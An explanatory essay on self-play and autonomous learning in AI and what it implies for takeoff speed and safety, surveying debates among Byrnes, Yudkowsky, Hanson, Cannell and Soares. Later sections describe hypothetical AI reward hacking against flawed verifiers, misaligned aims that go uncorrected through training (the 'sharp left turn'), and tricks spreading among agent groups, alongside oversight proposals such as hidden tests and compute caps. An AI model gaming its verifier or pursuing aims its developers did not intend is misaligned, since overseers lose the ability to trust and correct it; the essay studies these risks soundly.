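Real-world experience is slow and expensive to collect. A robot that needed one minute per attempt would take about 84 years to match the number of training games of chess that AlphaZero played in nine hours. A thousand robots could do it in a month, but someone would have to buy and repair them. Many experiments in medicine or engineering take months each. An agent that learns under these limits has to learn far more from each attempt than AlphaZero did.

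Starting from human text takes much less work than starting from nothing, because the text records the results of experiments people have already done. Hughes and colleagues want systems that go beyond human data, but they see a further advantage in starting with it. Models trained on text have absorbed a sense of what people find interesting, which narrows the search for new ideas. An agent without that sense could spend years on true but useless discoveries. They therefore recommend adding open-ended learning to language models.

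Results from 2026 also count against the strongest version of Silver and Sutton's argument. The Decoder reports that Sutton argued generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries. An internal Claude model has since found the core of a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with no human input. But mathematics is the easiest case for a model that starts from text, because the model can test an idea by calculation, without a laboratory.

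AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the versions of AlphaGo that began with human games, so starting from human examples can become unnecessary. But it could begin with random moves because even a random game of Go ends with a score, whereas a random sequence of laboratory actions would almost never produce a result worth learning from.

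## What this implies for the speed and safety of AI progress

AlphaZero started from random moves and outperformed a champion chess program after four hours of training. If a general AI system could teach itself the same way, people might have little time to find out what it could do, or whether it still did what they wanted.

### The case for a sudden jump

In his 2023 comment describing AlphaZero's training, Byrnes proposed that a fast "takeoff", the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, could begin when somebody gets autonomous learning to work stably in language models or other systems with similarly broad abilities. He pointed out that AlphaZero was among the first programs of its kind to work at all, yet it became superhuman within days. A stable method for a general system would presumably not be limited to one field, so abilities could jump in biology and business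 as well as in mathematics.

Another commenter in the thread saw nothing special about autonomous learning. The commenter expected companies to use human text as long as they have enough of it and a model learns more from it, for the same compute, than from its own output. Autonomous learning would become decisive only when text runs short. Progress could then jump if nobody found a good way to do without text for years and then somebody did, with the effect of a hundredfold increase in compute within a short time. But any large improvement in algorithms that arrives late could cause a similar jump. The commenter guessed that autonomous learning would need less than 100 times as much compute as learning from text, and perhaps only five times as much.

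Byrnes answered with a thought experiment. Suppose you have a week to come up with a good new experiment in AI. You can spend it reading randomly chosen papers and textbooks at exactly one second per word, or you can follow whatever seems promising, stop to think, and reread the confusing parts. Byrnes thinks you would obviously get much further the second way, and that training on text resembles the first. If so, choosing what to study would help a great deal even with unlimited text.

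The other commenter agreed about people and agreed that current AI learns very inefficiently. A system that suddenly learned as efficiently as a person would certainly take off fast. At one second per token, a training run of 10 trillion tokens is about 317,000 years of study. But the commenter expected efficiency to rise in many steps and saw no reason to think autonomous learning would be an unusually large one. The disagreement is therefore about how much autonomous learning would raise efficiency, which arguments about AlphaZero alone cannot settle.

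Progress since then has come in several steps. AlphaProof learned from its own proofs in 2024, R1-Zero from checked answers in 2025, and J-Zero from a judge that trained alongside it in 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report, notes that the later stages of training, often built on artificial reinforcement learning tasks, have begun to use as much compute as general training on text, or more. The commenter's guess that most of the compute would keep going to text now looks too cautious, but the gradual shift supports their main point. By 2025, Byrnes also expected the transition to take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, though he thought people would waste the time. None of these three systems has the general judgment he has in mind, so the step that worries him may still lie ahead.

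### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), long debated whether one AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written in October 2017, Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence that one could. By his account, Hanson expected AI to depend on knowledge built up field by field and on parts made by many specialised companies, so that no single project could get far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge humans had built up over centuries and still played better than its predecessors. One laboratory built it, with a simpler design than theirs.

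Yudkowsky also stressed how fast Go programs had improved. In about two years, they went from never having come close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. He had expected such speed mainly from AI that improves its own design, which AlphaGo Zero did not do, and had lost money betting against progress this fast.

Hanson replied that computer science has always had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, a standard way to fit a line to data. AlphaGo Zero, in his view, was one more. He doubted that one small system could beat the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. He expected such breadth to require complicated combinations of many tools, and he thought the best evidence would be how complicated broadly capable systems turn out to be. In 2017, the human brain was arguably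 the only example of such a system.

Language models also provide some evidence for each side of the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson. Their basic design is fairly simple for such broad abilities, which favours Yudkowsky's view, but they acquired those abilities from an enormous body of human text, which favours Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge. The industry that supplies their training tasks also resembles the network of specialised companies Hanson describes. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire experts to build simulated workplaces for AI agents, with documents, spreadsheets and marking criteria for a task such as an international company buyout. AI laboratories buy thousands of these simulated workplaces, and invertedpassion puts the market at $10 billion.

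DeepMind's lead in Go did not last either. KataGo overtook Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation, and volunteers now train KataGo on their own computers. The history of Go programs therefore gives more support to Yudkowsky's claim that AI can improve quickly than to his claim that one project could leave everyone else behind.

### Whether Go is too simple

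Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argued that Go is a poor guide to AI progress because the game is so simple. In his view, a very small network can learn nearly everything about predicting good moves, and a larger one gains nothing. The brain's enormous capacity is therefore mostly wasted on Go, while the program has the advantage of vastly more practice. Cannell does expect AI to surpass people in general ability, but smoothly, in step with the growth of compute.

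One reader objected that if Cannell were right, AI's advantage over humans should shrink as tasks become more complex, yet AI is also superhuman at Dota 2, a team video game much more complicated than Go. Cannell answered that Dota 2 is only slightly more complicated in the sense that matters, because a single cheap processor core can simulate its world perfectly, and he suggested driving as a better test.

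The same reader thought the argument proved too much, since similar reasoning about brains would seem to rule out humans becoming far more capable than other animals. Another reader pointed out that Cannell had already attributed that difference to human culture, which no earlier animal had.

The experiments on network size count against part of Cannell's argument, since KataGo's larger network ended up well ahead of its smaller one. But even a network a hundred times the size of AlphaZero's would be tiny compared with a human brain. Cannell's remark about the cheap processor may matter more than his claim about size. A computer can check proofs and run programs exactly, as it can simulate Go, but it can't simulate a courtroom or a hospital exactly.

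### How slow gains can still overtake people quickly

In the controlled experiments on board games, ratings along the compute frontier rose by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase in compute. This pattern does not by itself rule out a sudden jump, because the time each gain takes depends on how much hardware is available as well as how much compute it requires.

As an invented example, suppose a program reaches beginner level after one hour of training on one chip. It gains 300 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a world champion is 1,500 points above a beginner:

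| Points above a beginner | Compute (chip-hours) | Time on one chip | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 hour | less than a second |
| 1,500 (world champion) | 100,000 | 11 years | 10 hours |
| 1,800 | 1 million | 114 years | 4 days |
| 2,100 | 10 million | 1,140 years | 6 weeks |
| 2,400 | 100 million | 11,400 years | 14 months |

With 10,000 chips, the program covers the whole human range in ten hours and then needs more than a year to gain the next 900 rating points. The first day would look like an explosion to someone watching, even though the ratings form a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. AlphaZero's four hours of chess training fit this pattern. It used 5,000 chips to generate games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the same work.

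The example assumes that the work divides perfectly among the chips and that the network never reaches a plateau. But a single language model seems to approach a ceiling under reinforcement learning, so it could stop improving before it reaches the best human level. Without a reliable verifier, it could stop even sooner, as R-Zero did after a few rounds. An AlphaZero-like jump is therefore most plausible in mathematics and programming, where solutions can be checked easily and exactly. In most other work, progress would have to wait for better judges or for results from the real world.

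A new method could also be worth more if people discover it later, when training runs are larger. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that many past improvements to language models saved more compute in large training runs than in small ones. Replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with a transformer cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of about 6 in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and about 28 in runs of 10¹⁷. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithms became about 21,400 times as efficient at the training sizes companies used, but only about 155 times as efficient for runs held at 10¹⁸ operations.

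If autonomous learning follows this pattern, a long delay would make its arrival more abrupt, as in the commenter's scenario. But a long delay becomes less likely as training runs grow, because a good method is easier to notice in larger runs. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that nobody could overlook the difference for long. It suspects that reinforcement learning on checkable answers also works better at larger scales, but finds no conclusive evidence.

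### Other routes past human level

Autonomous learning is only one way AI could surpass people. In *What comes after AGI?*, an essay for Google DeepMind's DeepMind Institute, Genewein (2026) discusses four routes from artificial general intelligence (AGI), or roughly human-level AI, to superintelligence. The routes are larger models with more data, new technical approaches, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. *From AGI to ASI* covers the same four and predicts that progress on one will speed up the others.

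That report compares different kinds of self-improvement to human history. Changing an AI's code or chips resembles genetic evolution, while producing knowledge that later systems can reuse resembles culture. It puts AlphaZero in the second group because AlphaZero learned from its own games while its design stayed fixed. A system that did both could improve faster. The report leaves open whether self-improvement would accelerate explosively, gradually stop or fall somewhere in between.

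Several obstacles would remain. A system that can't evaluate its own work may stop improving or get worse, which the report calls one of the most plausible practical barriers. Research also tends to get harder as a field matures. Improving computer chips at the historical pace, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. But the report estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, so a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year.

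Faster thinking does little to speed up experiments. In the 2023 thread, a third participant imagined a person who spends a week choosing an experiment that has a 50% chance of success, and an AI that spends an hour choosing one that has a 75% chance. If each experiment takes three weeks to run, the AI gets only about twice as many successes per day. Byrnes replied that this example was about thinking speed, whereas he was talking about learning. He said that someone who spends a week on a problem is permanently better at it afterwards, so their next experiment should be better.

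Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports on a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained as much on benchmarks in the past year as they would previously have gained in two, and it attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code. That would mean AI added about 0.8 years of extra progress.

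METR stressed that the estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the assessment shortly before selling shares to the public and withheld the evidence that METR found most useful. This is also AI-driven research, not autonomous learning, and invertedpassion says the reinforcement learning behind such models still depends on tasks and marking criteria from human experts.

### The sharp left turn

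An AI's alignment is how well its aims match what its developers intended. In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, described a possible "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology but its alignment fails to keep up. He argued that this might happen. The AI would behave well in the situations its training covered, then become capable of things nobody had trained it to do well or safely.

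*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes Yudkowsky's argument that contact with the world corrects a system's false beliefs but not its bad aims. A system that misunderstands physics makes wrong predictions, and training on the errors improves it. But many different aims can produce the same good behaviour in every training case. If the system has learned the wrong one, nothing corrects it until its behaviour differs from what was intended, and by then the system may be very capable.

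Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire because those drives usually helped them do so. Human abilities later carried over to tasks our ancestors had never practised, such as building moon rockets. But human desires now lead to descendants less reliably, since people invented contraception and choose to use it.

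Byrnes restates the argument in terms of his three ingredients of progress: generation, selection and open-ended accumulation. An AI with all three would keep discovering things, and each discovery would give it new options and new ways of understanding its situation. These would create a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in its training and those it later faces. AlphaZero can't create such a shift, because learning more about chess never adds a legal move or changes what counts as winning.

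He tells a story about Ev, a demigod who designs the first humans 100,000 years ago. She wants them to leave many descendants, so she gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and a drive to explore. She tests them in prehistoric Africa and then leaves them alone. When she returns, she finds ice cream, contraceptives and people exploring imaginary worlds in video games. The humans still have the brains she built, but their own inventions have put them in situations she never tested.

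Byrnes prefers this story to the usual comparison with evolution because Ev designs a learning algorithm and its rewards, as AI developers do, and the learning happens within human lifetimes. It is less clear whether Ev should be disappointed. Some writers he cites point out that humans have survived and still have children, so her plan may have worked reasonably well.

KataGo's weakness complicates one half of the argument, because it shows that abilities do not always carry over to new situations either. The ring attack led to positions that KataGo had rarely or never met in its own games, and it played them badly even though the object of the game was the same. Yudkowsky's asymmetry could still hold. A lost game shows up in the score, and more training can reduce the weakness, as it partly did for KataGo, but a wrong aim might never produce a visible loss during training.

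### Why some researchers expect alignment to hold

Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope argue almost the reverse. In Byrnes's summary of their argument, people usually know what they want long before they know how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a devastating virus can still firmly oppose making one. If developers can teach an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will already cover many things it can't yet do. When the AI is unsure, it can ask a person or act cautiously.

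One commenter on Byrnes's essay added that language models learn from a far more detailed account of human values than Ev's handful of drives. Their training text includes court judgments, works of philosophy and many descriptions of how people felt about what others did. The commenter also expected abilities to grow gradually. If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find and fix its problems before they build the next one.

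Byrnes replied that this evidence comes from models that have not yet made the transition he is worried about. He argued that humans have much the same brains as 100,000 years ago but have gained vastly greater abilities without anyone redesigning them, while language models had improved only because people kept giving them more data and better training. The commenter answered that the speed of the transition still matters, because a gradual one would give some warning.

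Byrnes traces much of the dispute to different assumptions about supervision. The optimists mostly picture people taking part in every step, as they did when using chatbots in 2025. If the AI discovers something, a person can decide what to do about it before the next step. The pessimists picture a system that takes many steps without people. Both could be right about the case they have in mind, and the dispute would then be about how long people will stay involved.

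He doubts that they will. A company that wants an AI to run a business needs one that can work out new things without waiting for approval. He also thinks plans to have AI do most of the research on its own alignment are circular. An AI able to replace human researchers would need all three ingredients, so the dangerous transition would come before the AI could help.

Another hope is that an AI with good motives would keep them while learning on its own, and would apply its creativity to protein folding or factory design rather than to new ways of satisfying its own drives. Soares thinks the skills needed for discovery include reflecting on one's own thinking, which would lead the AI to reconsider its aims. Byrnes is undecided and thinks the answer depends on how the AI gained its abilities.

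He also worries about AI that stays obedient. People already fund research on dangerous viruses that he thinks carries risks far out of proportion to its benefits, and an obedient AI would help them. An AI that talked them out of it would need good judgment of its own, which it could not simply copy from the people it was correcting. Another option he considers is to give AI humanlike social instincts and accept whatever it comes to value, as each generation of people accepts the next. He does not expect current training methods to produce such an AI by default. He is mostly pessimistic overall, but he doesn't claim that failure is certain.

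### Cheating for the score

Training can reward the wrong behaviour from the start, so a system can go wrong without inventing anything new. The longer a model trains against a flawed verifier, the more chances it has to find and strengthen behaviour that the verifier wrongly accepts. For this reason, DeepSeek stopped its preference training after a few hundred steps.

Byrnes suspects that new inventions could make the problem worse. In his story, ice cream, video games and social media are more direct ways to satisfy the drives Ev built into humans than anything in prehistoric Africa was, and he compares this to reward hacking. He doesn't think everyone who learns from rewards must end up doing this, and he himself has no wish to take cocaine. But a culture with enough time and technology seems to drift toward it. He worries that AI companions could satisfy the drives for friendship and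 love in the same way, and that an AI with humanlike social instincts might find similar shortcuts.

*From AGI to ASI* mentions iterated amplification, a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for making a system more capable without losing its alignment. Developers repeatedly split hard tasks into parts, so that weaker models can together do what none of them could do alone. *From AGI to ASI* still describes reliable evaluation of superhuman systems as an unsolved problem.

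Groups of agents add another risk, because one agent's mistake or trick could spread to the others. The same report treats defending such groups against cascades of persuasion as an open question. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages throughout their search for the Navier–Stokes proof. A proof checker could catch any false proof they produced, but most group work has no such final check. If a company trained a new model on the agents' records, a trick that had spread through the group could become part of the model's weights.

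### What to watch and what to limit

If Byrnes is right, the main thing to limit is how much an AI learns between human checks. He supports testing an AI before release but doesn't expect tests to give high confidence, because nobody can test situations that depend on ideas the AI hasn't had yet. He puts more weight on supervising the system while it runs, including spot-checks, tools for examining what happens inside a network, and designs that let people correct the system.

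Learning after release would make this more urgent. In January 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that Google was exploring whether models can keep learning "out in the wild" after training, according to Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). A safety test done at release might then be out of date a month later because the system's weights had changed. Developers would have to repeat their tests as the weights changed, and keep earlier versions to return to.

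People who expect alignment to carry over can support many of the same checks for a different reason. They think each check gives the AI another chance to learn what people want. The commenter who expected gradual progress would pay most attention to how much each model differs from the last, since a method that works on one model is more likely to work on the next if the two are similar. A large, unexplained rise in ability during one training run would be a reason to stop and test again.

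People worried mainly about reward hacking would monitor the verifier. Developers can keep some tests hidden from the system, as Chen and colleagues did with their research agents, and compare the hidden-test scores with the training scores. A widening gap suggests that the system is learning to exploit the training tests. Groups of agents could also check work before sharing it, which would make tricks less likely to spread. A better verifier would remove one of the main limits on autonomous learning, so work that makes training safer could also make it faster.

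Governments could also limit the size of training runs. A cap on compute would restrict self-play and other practice, because a system uses compute to generate its own data as well as to learn from it. Forethought discusses a proposed cap of 10²⁴ operations, whose drafters note that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run at the cap in five years would be as effective as a run about 240 times larger today. Forethought thinks caps would weaken more slowly than this, because many past improvements helped much less when compute stayed fixed. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, Forethought's rough figure for small runs of fixed size, the factor after five years would be about 25 instead of 240.

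Self-play in Go is a reason for caution about the lower figure, because KataGo reduced the compute needed fiftyfold in the same year that Facebook described ELF OpenGo. A cap would also have to count learning after release. Otherwise, a developer could train a small model up to the limit and let it keep learning in use.
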